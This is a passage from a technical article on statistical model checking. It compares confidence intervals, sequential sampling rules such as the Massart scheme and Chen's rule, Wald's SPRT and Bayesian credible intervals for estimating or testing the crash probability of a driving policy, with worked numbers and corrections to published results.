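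The Blyth-Still-Casella interval and a later one by Wang are sound and, in a specific sense, the shortest possible. Budde and colleagues nevertheless recommend Clopper-Pearson because the shorter intervals are complicated to program and require a great deal of computation. Meggendorfer and colleagues add that Blyth-Still-Casella and similar methods give much the same results as Clopper-Pearson and offer no direct way to calculate n in advance. These are good reasons for a general-purpose tool, but they matter less for a single interval from a few dozen drives with a real car, where even a long computation costs less than another day of driving.

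### What the tools use by default

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of eleven tools, using the tools' publications and, for some, the software or documentation available in 2024. Eight of the tools return an interval for a probability when the user fixes the number of runs n, and five of these use a sound method. Cosmos and UPPAAL use Clopper-Pearson, while C-SMC, Plasma Lab and the previous version of MODES use Hoeffding's bound. Of the other three, PRISM uses Student's t, FIG uses the uncorrected Wilson interval and SBIP uses the normal approximation.

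The result is worse when the user specifies ε, because only two of the ten tools, Plasma Lab and SBIP, are then sound. Cosmos and UPPAAL can already compute Clopper-Pearson intervals, but when given ε they recompute an interval as runs come in and stop when it is narrow enough. Cosmos uses the Wald interval and UPPAAL uses Clopper-Pearson, and neither procedure is sound. Fixing this takes little programming. The tools would calculate n from the worst case p̂ = 1/2, do that many runs, and compute one Clopper-Pearson interval at the end.

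The researchers built this into their own tool, MODES, but the extended version of their paper is inconsistent about which interval the tool uses. Its table of tools lists the corrected Wilson interval as the new default for probabilities, while the text says that MODES uses Clopper-Pearson. According to a footnote, release 3.1.273, which they used for their experiments, had the Wilson default, and release 3.1.281 changed it to Clopper-Pearson. The table in the published conference paper lists 3.1.281 with Clopper-Pearson, so the extended version's text is right about the newer release and its table describes the older one.

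### Single transitions and whole runs

Most of the savings of up to two orders of magnitude reported in the abstract of *What Are the Odds?* don't come from better intervals. For algorithms that estimate every transition probability of an MDP, Meggendorfer and colleagues found that replacing Hoeffding's bound with Clopper-Pearson reduced the calculated number of samples by a factor of 1.20 to 1.44, averaging 1.28, on a set of benchmark models with δ = 0.1.

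This is less than the factor of 1.9 for a single crash probability at δ = 0.05, because the gain shrinks as δ gets smaller and each transition gets only a small share of δ. The gain ranged from 1.20 in a model with about 299,000 transitions to 1.44 in one with 52.

The larger savings come from the structure of the model. If an action has only two possible outcomes, one estimate gives both probabilities. If a state leads to the goal with certainty, the algorithm can ignore the transitions after it. Combining such simplifications with a better interval reduced the calculated number of samples by a factor of 1.75 on average. When the algorithm could also discard everything irrelevant to a particular question about the model, the average factor was about 91 and the highest about 1,579. In a separate comparison on sampled data, the full set of improvements reached the same precision as the standard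 method with between 2 and 134 times fewer samples.

A tester who records only whether each drive crashed can't combine these factors with the gain from Clopper-Pearson. With a fixed policy, there is only one probability to estimate, and all of δ already goes to it. Testing whole drives is an extreme case of one of the simplifications, which replaces a region of the model with the probabilities of leaving it through each exit. Here the region is the entire drive, and the exits are a crash and a safe finish.

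Meggendorfer and colleagues note a drawback of this simplification. If the exits are hard to reach, the number of steps in a single sample can grow exponentially with the size of the region, and the estimate does not use the intermediate steps. The step limit H caps the length of a drive, but a drive of 10,000 steps still adds only one 0 or 1 to the binomial count.

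## Sampling until the estimate is precise enough

A fixed plan of 9,701 runs is long enough even for a policy that crashes in half of its drives. Most policies in a safety test crash less often than that, and the early results usually show this. After 500 drives with 10 crashes, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 0.010 to 0.036. At the upper end of that interval, the variance of a single outcome is about 0.035, a seventh of the 0.25 that the plan allows for. A tester who uses these results to adjust the number of runs can stop much sooner.

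Ballarini, Forlin and colleagues (2009) used an early version of this idea in *Efficient Parallel Statistical Model Checking of Biochemical Networks*. Their program first did the number of runs that would suffice if p were 0 or 1. It then moved the resulting estimate by ε towards 1/2 as a precaution, recalculated the number of runs needed, and continued until it had done enough. For ε = 0.025 and 99% confidence, this took up to 88% fewer runs than the 2,648 needed when planning for p = 1/2. But Ballarini and colleagues did not prove that the error probability stays within δ, and they calculated the number of runs from the unsound Wilson interval. A sound version needs a bound that gives fewer runs for small p and a sound way to establish that p is small.

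### The Massart bound

The proof of Hoeffding's bound limits the probability of an estimate that is too high to e^(−snε + nL(s)), and then replaces L(s) with s²/8, which removes p. If we keep L(s) and choose the best s for the actual p, the limit becomes e^(−nD), where

D = (p + ε) ln((p + ε)/p) + (1 − p − ε) ln((1 − p − ε)/(1 − p)).

This expression is awkward to solve for p or to compare across values of p. A simpler one comes from writing v(q) = q(1 − q) for the variance at q. Then D equals the integral of (ε − t)/v(p + t) for t from 0 to ε. The weights ε − t add up to ε²/2, and the weighted average of t is ε/3. Since 1/v is a convex function, its weighted average is at least its value at the average point, so D is at least ε²/(2v(p + ε/3)). Therefore

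P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−nε² / (2v(p + ε/3))).

For estimates that are too low, the same argument gives v(p − ε/3) instead. When p is below 1/2, v(p + ε/3) is the larger of the two, so using it for both sides is safe. The result is the Massart bound, named after a 1990 paper by Pascal Massart:

n ≥ (2 ln(2/δ) / ε²) · v(p + ε/3).

When p is above 1/2, the tester swaps the roles of crash and no crash. Since v is at most 1/4, the Massart bound never requires more runs than Hoeffding's.

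Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2017), in *Sequential Schemes for Frequentist Estimation of Properties in Statistical Model Checking*, compare it with two older bounds. One is the usual formula, which they call the Okamoto bound. The other is a sharper inequality by Hoeffding that includes p and replaces 2ε² in the usual formula with ε² ln((1 − p)/p)/(1 − 2p). For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the three formulas give these numbers of runs:

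| p | Okamoto | Hoeffding with p | Massart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 18,445 | 9,100 | 1,682 |
| 0.05 | 18,445 | 11,276 | 3,725 |
| 0.1 | 18,445 | 13,432 | 6,836 |
| 0.3 | 18,445 | 17,415 | 15,591 |

Hoeffding's sharper form improves only slowly as p falls, because p enters through a logarithm. The number of runs the Massart bound requires falls almost in proportion to p, but it still includes the loss from Markov's inequality. At p = 0.05, a normal approximation suggests that about 1,825 runs would be enough, half of what the Massart bound requires.

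Jegourel and colleagues print 3,283 runs for the Massart bound at p = 0.05, but their theorem gives 3,725, since v(0.05 + 0.0033) is about 0.0505 and 2 ln(2/δ)/ε² is about 73,778. The printed figure comes from using v(0.05 − 0.0033), about 0.0445. That term is for estimates that are too low, and their proof shows that the term for estimates that are too high determines the bound when p is below 1/2. With 3,283 runs, the bounds on the probabilities of the two errors add up to about 6.4%, more than the permitted 5%. The actual probability of missing by more than 0.01 is only about 0.9%, so 3,283 runs would be enough here, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

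### Updating the target after every run

The tester can't put p into the Massart bound, but can put in an upper limit for p. The algorithm that Jegourel and colleagues propose for an absolute margin divides δ into two parts. One part, δ′, is the permitted probability that a confidence interval for p is wrong. The rest, δ − δ′, is the permitted probability that the estimate misses although the interval is right. The algorithm starts with the Okamoto number as its target, 18,445 in the driving example, and repeats these steps:

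1. Do one run and update the number of runs and the number of failures.
2. Compute the Clopper-Pearson interval from a to b with confidence 1 − δ′.
3. Choose the value in the interval that is closest to 1/2. This is b if the whole interval lies below 1/2, a if it lies above, and 1/2 if the interval contains it.
4. Put this value and δ − δ′ into the Massart bound to get a new target, but never raise the target above the Okamoto number.
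5. Stop if the number of runs has reached the target, and report the share of failures.

As a precaution, Step 3 uses the value of p in the interval closest to 1/2, which has the largest variance and therefore requires the most runs. If the true p is in the interval, the target is at least as large as the one the tester would calculate from p itself. The probability of a miss is then at most δ − δ′ for the estimate plus δ′ for the interval, or δ in total. This argument is straightforward for one interval and one fixed n, but it doesn't obviously cover the algorithm, which recalculates both after every run.

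Suppose the tester sets δ′ = 0.025 and sees 20 crashes in the first 1,000 drives. The upper limit b is then about 0.032, and the Massart bound gives a target of about 3,000 drives. If the share of crashes stays at 2% as the tester runs more drives, b moves closer to 0.02 and the target falls. The number of completed drives reaches the target at about 2,590.

The 2017 paper misstates the theorem behind step 3. As printed, the theorem uses the end of the interval farthest from 1/2, which would make the target too small. The pseudocode uses the correct end, and *On the Sequential Massart Algorithm for Statistical Model Checking* (Jegourel, Sun and Dong, 2018) corrects the theorem.

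### Which formula produced the results

The pseudocode in both papers also departs from the theorem by doubling the required target. A tester who implements the pseudocode gets a valid but longer test, with about 4,830 drives instead of 2,590 at p = 0.02.

The published results do not include this factor of 2. The clearest evidence comes from tests in which no run failed, because their length doesn't depend on chance. For ε = 0.02, δ = 0.05 and δ′ = 0.025, the pseudocode would stop after 602 runs without a failure, and the theorem's formula after 387. Jegourel and colleagues report a minimum of 243 runs. Leaving out the factor of 2 and replacing v(b + ε/3) with v(b − ε/3), the substitution that also produced 3,283, gives exactly 243. With both changes, the test should stop after about 2,110 runs at p = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, close to the reported average of 2,064.

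So the experiments tested a slightly more lenient rule than the one in the theorem. The theorem's own formula requires somewhat more runs than the published results show. At p = 0.02, the formula gives about a seventh of the Okamoto number, while the published average is a ninth.

### What the experiments found

Jegourel and colleagues tested the algorithm on a model of a system with twelve components that fail and undergo repair. The event of interest is that all twelve are out of order at once before the system returns to its initial state, in which everything works. The model has only 125 states, so they could compute the probability of this event with PRISM and adjust the failure rates until it had the value they wanted. They then ran the algorithm 200 times for each setting. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, they found:

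| p | Average runs | Estimates within 0.01 of p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 831 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 1,229 | 99% |
| 0.02 | 2,064 | 99.5% |
| 0.05 | 4,474 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 8,161 | 99.5% |
| 0.3 | 18,434 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 18,445 | 100% |

At every p, at least 99% of the estimates were within the margin, although the requirement was only 95%. An experiment with 200 repetitions can reveal a serious fault but can't show that coverage is at least 95% for all p. The high percentages indicate that the algorithm still does more runs than it needs to.

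The savings disappear at about p = 0.3, partly because the variance there is already 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25, and partly because δ is divided. With half of δ reserved for the interval, ln(2/(δ − δ′)) is 4.38 instead of 3.69, so the Massart bound requires 19% more runs than it would with all of δ. Near p = 1/2 the target would exceed the Okamoto number, and only the limit in step 4 keeps the test from becoming longer than a fixed-length one.

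Comparing the algorithm with the Okamoto number also makes its savings look larger, because a fixed Clopper-Pearson plan takes only 9,701 runs at any p. Compared with that plan, the algorithm saves runs only if p is at most a little above 0.1, or correspondingly close to 1. For a policy that crashes in 30% of its drives, the algorithm takes almost twice as many runs as the fixed plan.

When the probability and the margin are very small, the algorithm can need far fewer runs than the Okamoto bound. In a standard model of a cluster of workstations, the probability that service falls below a minimum quality within 1,000 time units is about 0.0005. The Okamoto bound requires 184,443,973 runs to estimate this probability to within 0.0001 at 95% confidence, while the algorithm took about 462,000 on average over five tests. In a model of two queues in a row, with p about 0.155, ε = 0.01 and δ =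 0.001, the algorithm averaged 22,355 runs, compared with 38,005 for the bound. It saved no runs in a model of a server polling its clients, where p was about 0.54.

### Dividing the error probability

The 2017 experiments used δ′ = δ/2, but Jegourel and colleagues found a year later that this is not the best choice for most p. They varied δ′ with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, averaging 150 tests for each value. Sampling took the fewest runs with δ′ between 0.0001 and 0.001 at p = 0.02, and between 0.01 and 0.015 at p = 0.25. The best value depends on p, so the tester can't calculate it in advance, but Jegourel and colleagues advise choosing one closer to 0 than to δ.

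Reducing δ′ from 0.025 to 0.001 makes the interval wider, by a factor of about 1.5 for a large sample. But it leaves almost all of δ for the estimate, which then needs only about 0.5% extra runs instead of 19%. At p = 0.1, this reduced the average from 8,161 runs to 7,192, and at p = 0.3 from 18,434 to 15,826. At p = 0.02 the average barely changed, from 2,064 to 2,031. At p = 0.005 it rose from 831 to 971, because a test that ends after only a handful of failures already has a wide interval, and widening it further adds more runs than the change saves.

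Jegourel and colleagues also tried replacing the Clopper-Pearson interval with approximate ones. With the Wald interval, the average number of runs at p = 0.02 fell to 1,629, but at p = 0.01 only 92.5% of the estimates were within the margin. The Agresti-Coull interval, which applies the Wald formula after adding some imaginary successes and failures to the data, took 1,753 runs at p = 0.02 and kept at least 98% of the estimates within the margin at every p tested. They recommend it as a compromise. But its coverage can fall below 1 − δ′, and the theorem then no longer limits the total error to δ. If the test is meant to support a safety claim, a 14% saving seems a poor reason to give up that guarantee.

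The 2018 paper also describes a way to run the algorithm on several machines. Each machine gets an equal share of the maximum number of runs and stops early once its results suggest it has done its share of the target. A server then combines the results. If the total is still too small, it distributes the remaining runs and starts another round. The machines exchange data only between rounds, but they must wait for the slowest one in each round.

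### Chen's rule

In 2013 Jianhua Chen published a simpler rule that uses neither a confidence interval nor a division of δ. The tester continues as long as

n < (2 ln(2/δ) / ε²) · [1/4 − (|p̂ − 1/2| − 2ε/3)²].

For estimates well below 1/2, the expression in square brackets equals v(p̂ + 2ε/3). The Massart term for estimates that are too low, v(p − ε/3), has this same value when the estimate is too low by exactly ε, so that p = p̂ + ε. The rule therefore stops when the Massart bound on the probability of an estimate this low would be at most δ/2. For an estimate that is too high by ε, the term is v(p̂ − 2ε/3), which is smaller, so the same n is large enough for that side as well.

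In the driving example, the rule requires 1,915 runs if the estimate is 0.02, and it never stops before 489 runs, even if no drive ends in a crash. Jegourel and colleagues tested the rule and measured an average of 1,900 runs at p = 0.02, compared with 2,064 for their own algorithm. At p = 0.1 the averages were 7,035 and 8,161. At least 98% of Chen's estimates were within the margin at every p.

The rule has no complete proof. Interpreting it through the Massart bound is valid for a fixed n, but here n depends on the same results as p̂. According to Jegourel and colleagues, Chen proved that the error stays within the margin on one side and only conjectured the other side from experiments. They recommend their own algorithm for this reason. Budde and colleagues add that even the one-sided proof doesn't cover p close to 1/2.

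Budde and colleagues also calculated the rule's coverage exactly for ε = 0.05 and 90% confidence, by adding up the probabilities of all the ways a test can end. They found no value of p at which coverage fell below 90%. This is much stronger evidence than 200 simulated tests, but it applies to only one combination of ε and δ, and the calculation requires a great deal of computation for small margins. The rule needs fewer runs than a fixed Clopper-Pearson plan, which takes 290, only if p is below about 0.11 or above about 0.89. At p = 1/2, it needs nearly 600.

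SMC Storm, a recent tool for robotic systems, nevertheless uses it by default when the user specifies ε, as did MODES before switching to a fixed plan.

### A pilot sample and a second, fixed number

A tester who wants to benefit from a small p without relying on an unfinished proof can take two separate samples. The procedure has a fixed number of runs in each:

1. Do a pilot of n₁ runs and compute a one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound b for p, using a part δ₁ of the error probability.
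2. Calculate n₂ from the Massart bound with b in place of p and δ − δ₁ in place of δ. If b is 1/2 or more, use the Okamoto number for δ − δ₁.
3. Do n₂ new runs and estimate p from these alone.

The bound b is below p with probability at most δ₁. If b is at least p, n₂ is large enough for the true p, and the second estimate fails to meet the required precision with probability at most δ − δ₁. The total probability of failure is therefore at most δ. The second sample has to be new because the pilot results determine n₂. Once the pilot is over, n₂ is fixed, and the new runs are independent of it.

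For the driving policy with p = 0.02, the tester might choose δ₁ = 0.01 and a pilot of 1,000 drives. A typical pilot has 20 crashes, which gives an upper bound of about 0.033. With the remaining 0.04 of the error probability, the Massart bound then requires about 2,730 new drives, so the whole test takes about 3,730. The size of the pilot matters less than one might expect. Assuming that exactly 2% of the pilot drives end in a crash, the totals are:

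| Pilot drives | Upper bound for p | Second sample | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.057 | 4,430 | 4,630 |
| 500 | 0.040 | 3,240 | 3,740 |
| 1,000 | 0.033 | 2,730 | 3,730 |
| 2,000 | 0.029 | 2,420 | 4,420 |

A short pilot leaves p too uncertain, and a long one uses drives that don't count towards the estimate. For pilots of 500 to 1,000 drives, the two effects roughly cancel out. The total is about a fifth of the Okamoto number and less than half of the 9,701 drives in a fixed Clopper-Pearson plan.

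The second stage can be shorter still if the tester uses the binomial distribution directly, rather than the Massart bound, to calculate how many drives are enough for every p up to 0.033. A normal approximation gives roughly 1,400 drives, for a total of about 2,400. Budde and colleagues, crediting a 2024 paper by Bu and Sun, describe a similar method that sets the size of the second stage from the Clopper-Pearson interval at the worst value the pilot allows. They consider such two-step methods sound and better than a fixed plan, and note that a tester can add more steps. They also place the 2019 journal version of the Massart scheme in this group, although the 2017 and 2018 pseudocode updates the interval after every run.

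A two-stage test takes more drives than a single-stage test when p turns out to be large. If the policy crashes in about half of its drives, the pilot of 1,000 drives doesn't reduce the number needed in the second stage. The Okamoto bound then requires 19,561 more drives for the remaining error probability of 0.04, so the test takes 20,561 in total, compared with 18,445 in a single stage. With exact binomial calculations in the second stage, the total is about 11,600, compared with 9,701 for a single-stage test that also uses them.

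## Testing a safety threshold instead of estimating the probability

A team deciding whether to release the driving policy may not care whether p is 0.002 or 0.004, as long as it is below a limit of 0.01. Testing whether p is below the limit can take far fewer runs than estimating p. Suppose the team wants to approve policies with p = 0.005 and reject those with p = 0.01. Estimating p to within 0.0025 and checking whether the estimate is above or below 0.0075 would take 295,111 runs under Hoeffding's bound at δ = 0.05. A fixed-size test designed for the two values needs 3,137, and a test that can stop early averages about 1,700. If a policy crashes in half of its drives, the test that can stop early rejects it after about ten runs, while the estimate still takes all 295,111.

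The early-stopping test is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). Wald published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), and Younes and Simmons introduced it to statistical model checking. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) still describes it as the traditional choice for questions about a threshold.

### Wald's likelihood ratio

The tester chooses two values, p₀ for a policy that should pass and p₁ for one that should fail, with p₀ < p₁. The tester also chooses two error probabilities. The probability of rejecting a policy with p = p₀ should be at most α, and the probability of accepting one with p = p₁ should be at most β. After n runs with x failures, the likelihood ratio

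R = p₁ˣ(1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ˣ / (p₀ˣ(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ˣ)

shows how much more probable the results are if p = p₁ than if p = p₀. The tester updates R after every run, rejects the policy once R reaches an upper limit A, accepts it once R falls to a lower limit B, and otherwise continues.

To find the limits, let a be the actual probability of rejecting a policy with p = p₀, and b the actual probability of accepting one with p = p₁. Every sequence of results that ends in rejection is at least A times as probable under p₁ as under p₀. The test ends with probability 1, so adding up the probabilities of these sequences gives 1 − b ≥ A·a. In the same way, the sequences that end in acceptance give b ≤ B(1 − a). These sums include sequences of every length, so the limits hold even if the tester checks R after every run.

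Wald set A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α). The two inequalities then guarantee that a ≤ α/(1 − β) and b ≤ β/(1 − α), bounds slightly above the targets. They also imply that a + b ≤ α + β, so at most one error can exceed its target. Using A = 1/α and B = β instead guarantees that both errors meet their targets.

A policy with p below p₀ fails less often than one at p₀, so it is even less likely to be rejected. Likewise, a policy with p above p₁ is even less likely to pass than one at p₁. The two guarantees therefore hold for every p outside the gap between p₀ and p₁. Inside this gap, called the indifference region, neither guarantee applies.

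The tester can't remove the gap between p₀ and p₁. If they were equal, R would always be 1 and the test would never end. Any test with a fixed number of runs also needs a gap, because its probability of acceptance changes continuously with p and can't drop from 95% to 5% at a single point.

### A worked example

With p₀ = 0.005, p₁ = 0.01 and α = β = 0.05, A = 19 and B = 1/19. Each crash doubles R, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.99/0.995, a reduction of about 0.5%. A crash therefore adds 0.6931 to ln R, a clean run subtracts 0.005038, and the test ends when ln R is at least 2.944 or at most −2.944.

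If no run ends in a crash, the policy passes after 2.944/0.005038 runs, or 585. Each crash adds 0.6931/0.005038, or about 138, to the number of clean runs needed to pass. A policy with one crash passes after 724 runs, and one with ten crashes after 1,971. The policy fails if it has five crashes within the first 108 runs or ten within the first 801.

The average length follows from the average change per run. At p = 0.005 the logarithm changes by

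0.005 × 0.6931 − 0.995 × 0.005038 = −0.001547

per run on average. The test ends near −2.944 about 95% of the time and near +2.944 about 5% of the time, for an average of −2.650. Dividing this by −0.001547 gives about 1,710 runs. The same calculation at p = 0.01 gives about 1,360.

This is Wald's approximation, which assumes that the test stops with R exactly at a limit. A clean run lowers R only slightly, so R stops very close to B, but a crash doubles R and usually carries it past A. Accounting for this overshoot raises the averages by roughly 2% at p = 0.005 and 9% at p = 0.01. The test then rejects a policy with p = 0.005 only about 4% of the time, but accepts one with p = 0.01 slightly more than 5% of the time. The excess over 5% is tiny, but wrongly accepting a policy is the more dangerous error. Stricter limits of 20 and 1/20 remove the excess and raise the number of runs needed for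 a policy without crashes from 585 to 595.

The best fixed-size test with the same error probabilities takes 3,137 runs and accepts the policy if at most 22 end in a crash. At p = 0.005, the SPRT takes a little over half as many runs on average. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error probabilities needs fewer runs on average at p₀ or at p₁.

### What a longer test buys

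The exact binomial calculation showed that 299 clean runs are enough to put p below 0.01 with 95% confidence. The SPRT needs 585 even when no run crashes, because it also allows a policy to pass after a crash if enough clean runs follow. A policy with p = 0.01 completes 585 clean runs only 0.3% of the time. The rest of its 5% chance of passing comes from tests that continue after one or more crashes.

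Both tests therefore give nearly the same protection against a policy with p = 0.01. They differ in how they treat good policies. At p = 0.005, the probability of 299 clean runs is 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%, so the shorter test turns away more than three quarters of the policies that the team would like to approve. The table compares the two, using Wald's approximation for the SPRT:

| p | Passes 299 clean runs | Passes the SPRT | Average SPRT runs |
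|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 74% | over 99.9% | 680 |
| 0.005 | 22% | 95% | 1,710 |
| 0.0072 | 12% | 50% | 2,480 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 5% | 1,360 |
| 0.02 | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 330 |

To pass the 299-run test 95% of the time, a policy needs a crash probability of about 0.00017, or one crash in 5,800 drives. If the team has good reason to expect a policy that safe, the short test saves runs. Otherwise the test will often reject a policy that meets the limit, and the team may be tempted to repeat it. A policy with a crash probability of 0.01 has about a 22% chance of passing at least one of five attempts.

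### Policies inside the indifference region

*Reliable sequential testing for statistical model checking* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2013) raises the main objection to the SPRT, which is that its stated error probabilities apply only if p lies outside a gap the tester chooses before knowing p.

How much this matters depends on where the gap lies. In the worked example, p₁ is the safety limit itself, so every policy in the gap meets the limit. Accepting such a policy is not a safety error, and if the test rejects it, the team only loses a usable policy. Tools often place the gap differently. PRISM, which uses the SPRT by default for threshold questions, centres the gap on the threshold, and the user enters its half-width. With a threshold of 0.01 and a half-width of 0.0025, PRISM would test 0.0075 against 0.0125. A policy with p = 0.011 breaks the limit but would pass about a fifth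 of the time. The user has to enter a threshold of 0.0075 to get the hypotheses of the worked example.

The tester can also make the gap narrower. A fixed-size test then needs many more runs, since the number grows with the inverse square of the gap. The SPRT needs many runs only if p is close to the gap. For example, a fixed-size test of 0.009 against 0.01 takes about 102,000 runs. The SPRT averages about 51,000 for a policy with p = 0.009, but only about 3,260 for one with p = 0.001.

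Policies inside the gap also take the longest to test, because crashes and clean runs nearly cancel out in R. In the worked example, the longest average is about 2,480 runs, at p = 0.0072, which is still below the 3,137 runs of the fixed-size test. This advantage disappears when the tester wants smaller error probabilities. With α = β = 0.001, the SPRT averages about 13,700 runs at the same p, while a fixed-size test takes about 11,000.

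The SPRT has no maximum length, so a single test can need far more runs than average. A team with a limited budget can set a maximum number of runs and reject the policy if the test has not reached a decision by then. This cannot increase the probability of accepting an unsafe policy, but it raises the probability of rejecting a safe one.

### How the tests compare near the threshold

Every test has trouble when p is close to the threshold. Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2014), in *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking*, group the tests by what goes wrong in this case. The SPRT and its fixed-size counterpart may give the wrong answer too often. Tests that check whether a confidence interval contains the threshold may be inconclusive. The Azuma and Darling-Robbins tests, which are also sequential, always reach a conclusion with the stated reliability but can take extremely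 long.

The Azuma and Darling-Robbins tests track how far the number of successes x is from nθ, the number expected if p equals the threshold θ. They stop when this distance crosses a boundary that widens as n grows. The boundary must widen faster than √n, because random variation in x grows in proportion to √n and would otherwise eventually cross it by chance. It must also widen more slowly than n, or the test might never stop when p is close to θ. The Azuma boundary grows like n^(3/4) and the Darling-Robbins boundary like √(n log n). The tester has to guess the distance between p and θ, but a bad guess only makes the test longer.

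Reijsbergen and colleagues repeated each test 1,000 times on simulated yes/no outcomes with a known p, setting all error probabilities to 0.05. The table shows their results for a threshold of 0.2 and a true p of 0.21, with each test set up for a distance of 0.01:

| Test | Average runs | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPRT | 2,140 | 94.6% | 0% |
| Fixed size, with indifference region | 4,500 | 95.1% | 0% |
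| Interval from normal approximation | 17,100 | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| Azuma | 38,600 | 100% | 0% |
| Interval from Hoeffding's bound | 59,900 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Darling-Robbins | 170,000 | 100% | 0% |

The SPRT took an eighth as many runs as the normal interval, mostly because it distinguishes 0.21 from 0.19, while the interval has to distinguish 0.21 from 0.20. The wider gap alone reduces the fixed sample size from 17,100 runs to 4,500. Stopping early then saves a little more than half of those 4,500 runs, which is about a third of the total advantage on a logarithmic scale.

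A badly chosen gap can make the SPRT no more accurate than guessing. With a threshold of 0.5, a true p of 0.501 and a half-width of 0.1, the SPRT stopped after 68 runs on average and was right 48.2% of the time. The Darling-Robbins test, given an equally poor guess, was right in all 1,000 repetitions but needed about 27 million runs on average. The Azuma test did not reach an answer within its 60-second limit.

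When p was far from the threshold, however, narrowing the gap added far fewer runs to the SPRT than to the fixed-size test. With a threshold of 0.5 and a true p of 0.6, reducing the half-width from 0.1 to 0.001 increased the SPRT's average from 37 runs to 3,670, while the fixed-size test's requirement rose from 64 to 676,000. This supports choosing a narrow gap if the team expects a policy to be well below the limit.

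Reijsbergen and colleagues conclude that no single method is best for every user. Their experiments used thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5, so their run counts don't apply to a limit of 0.01, but the weaknesses they found still do because they follow from how the tests work. They also describe a variant that Younes published in 2006, which runs two SPRTs on the same results, one with its gap just above the threshold and the other just below. If the two disagree, the tester reports that p is too close to the threshold to call. By 2014, none of the major tools had implemented this variant or the Bayesian version of the SPRT.

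### A decision without an estimate

The SPRT doesn't show how far below the limit p lies. A policy that passes after 585 clean runs gets the same verdict as one that passes after 1,971 runs with ten crashes. If a team later tightens its limit to 0.002, it can't reuse that verdict for either policy.

The share of test runs that crash is a poor estimate of the crash probability p, because the decision to stop depends on that share. In the worked example, the SPRT accepts a policy only when the observed share is below 0.0072, so whenever it wrongly accepts a policy with p = 0.01, the share is too low. The Clopper-Pearson interval doesn't correct for this, since its proof assumes that the tester fixed n in advance.

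A test based on a confidence interval gives both a decision and a range for p, but it needs more runs and sometimes gives no decision. Alternatively, the team can use the SPRT to screen candidates and then estimate p from new runs for the policy it intends to release. This saves runs if most candidates fail, because the SPRT rejects a policy with p = 0.02 after a few hundred drives and the team doesn't have to do the extra runs needed to estimate p for that policy.

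## Bayesian intervals

A team that has seen 300 clean drives would often like to know how probable it is, given those drives, that p is below 0.01. Bayesian methods calculate this probability by treating p as uncertain. The tester describes what is known about p before the first run with a probability distribution, the prior, and updates it after each run. The updated distribution is the posterior, and an interval that contains 95% of its probability is a 95% credible interval. By contrast, the SPRT gives a verdict on the driving policy but no range for p, and the 95% in a Clopper-Pearson interval describes the procedure rather than the particular result.

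A prior supplies information such as how common unsafe policies are among the candidates. The earlier example required this information to calculate that 36% of the policies that passed a test were unsafe.

### Updating a Beta distribution

The usual prior for a failure probability is a Beta distribution with two positive parameters a and b, whose density is proportional to

p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1).

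Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior density by the probability of the observed results. Each crash contributes a factor p and each clean run a factor 1 − p, so after x crashes in n runs the posterior density is proportional to

p^(a+x−1) · (1 − p)^(b+n−x−1).

The posterior is again a Beta distribution, with parameters a + x and b + n − x. Updating therefore only requires counting crashes and clean runs, and a and b work like the numbers of each that the tester has already seen. The posterior mean is (x + a)/(n + a + b).

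With a = b = 1, the prior is uniform, so every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any drives. After 20 crashes in 1,000 drives, the 95% credible interval under this prior runs from about 0.013 to 0.031, almost the same as the Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.012 to 0.031.

### Stopping when the interval holds enough probability

Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2013), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification*, turned the posterior into a sampling algorithm. The user chooses ε, δ and the prior. The paper counts successes; in terms of failures, the algorithm repeats these steps:

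1. Do one run and update n and x.
2. Compute the posterior mean p̂.
3. Take the interval from p̂ − ε to p̂ + ε. If its lower end is below 0, use 0 to 2ε instead. If its upper end is above 1, use 1 − 2ε to 1.
4. Compute the posterior probability that p lies in the interval. Stop if it exceeds 1 − δ.

Zuliani and colleagues prove that the algorithm stops with probability 1. Whatever the results, the posterior variance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so an interval of fixed width around the mean eventually contains almost all of the posterior. With a uniform prior, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm needs at most about 9,600 drives. If 2% of drives end in a crash, it stops after about 770. That is close to the 750 drives a tester would need if they already knew that p was about 0.02, and far below the average of 2,064 for the sequential Massart algorithm.

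### The fuel-control experiments

Zuliani and colleagues tested the algorithm on a model of a fuel controller for a petrol engine, built in the simulation tool Simulink and its state-machine extension Stateflow. The controller compensates for one faulty sensor but shuts the engine down if two or more fail. The researchers added random one-second faults to three sensors, which measured exhaust oxygen, engine speed and manifold pressure. A run failed if the fuel flow stayed at zero for a full second within the first 100 seconds. With a uniform prior and ε = 0.01, they found:

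| Mean seconds between faults, by sensor | Estimated p | Runs at 99% | Runs at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 8 | 0.644 | 15,205 | 24,830 |
| 10, 8, 9 | 0.147 | 8,331 | 13,569 |
| 20, 10, 20 | 0.016 | 1,121 | 2,583 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 0.004 | 227 | 341 |
| Hoeffding, as printed | any | 23,026 | 34,539 |

The estimates of p in the table come from the 99% tests. For the most reliable system, the algorithm needed about a hundredth of the Hoeffding number of runs. The printed Hoeffding numbers are slightly too low for this comparison because they use the one-sided formula, which has ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2/δ). The two-sided bound requires 26,492 and 38,005 runs. A fixed Clopper-Pearson plan at 99% requires only about 16,700 runs, so the Bayesian algorithm saved less than a tenth of those runs for the least reliable system.

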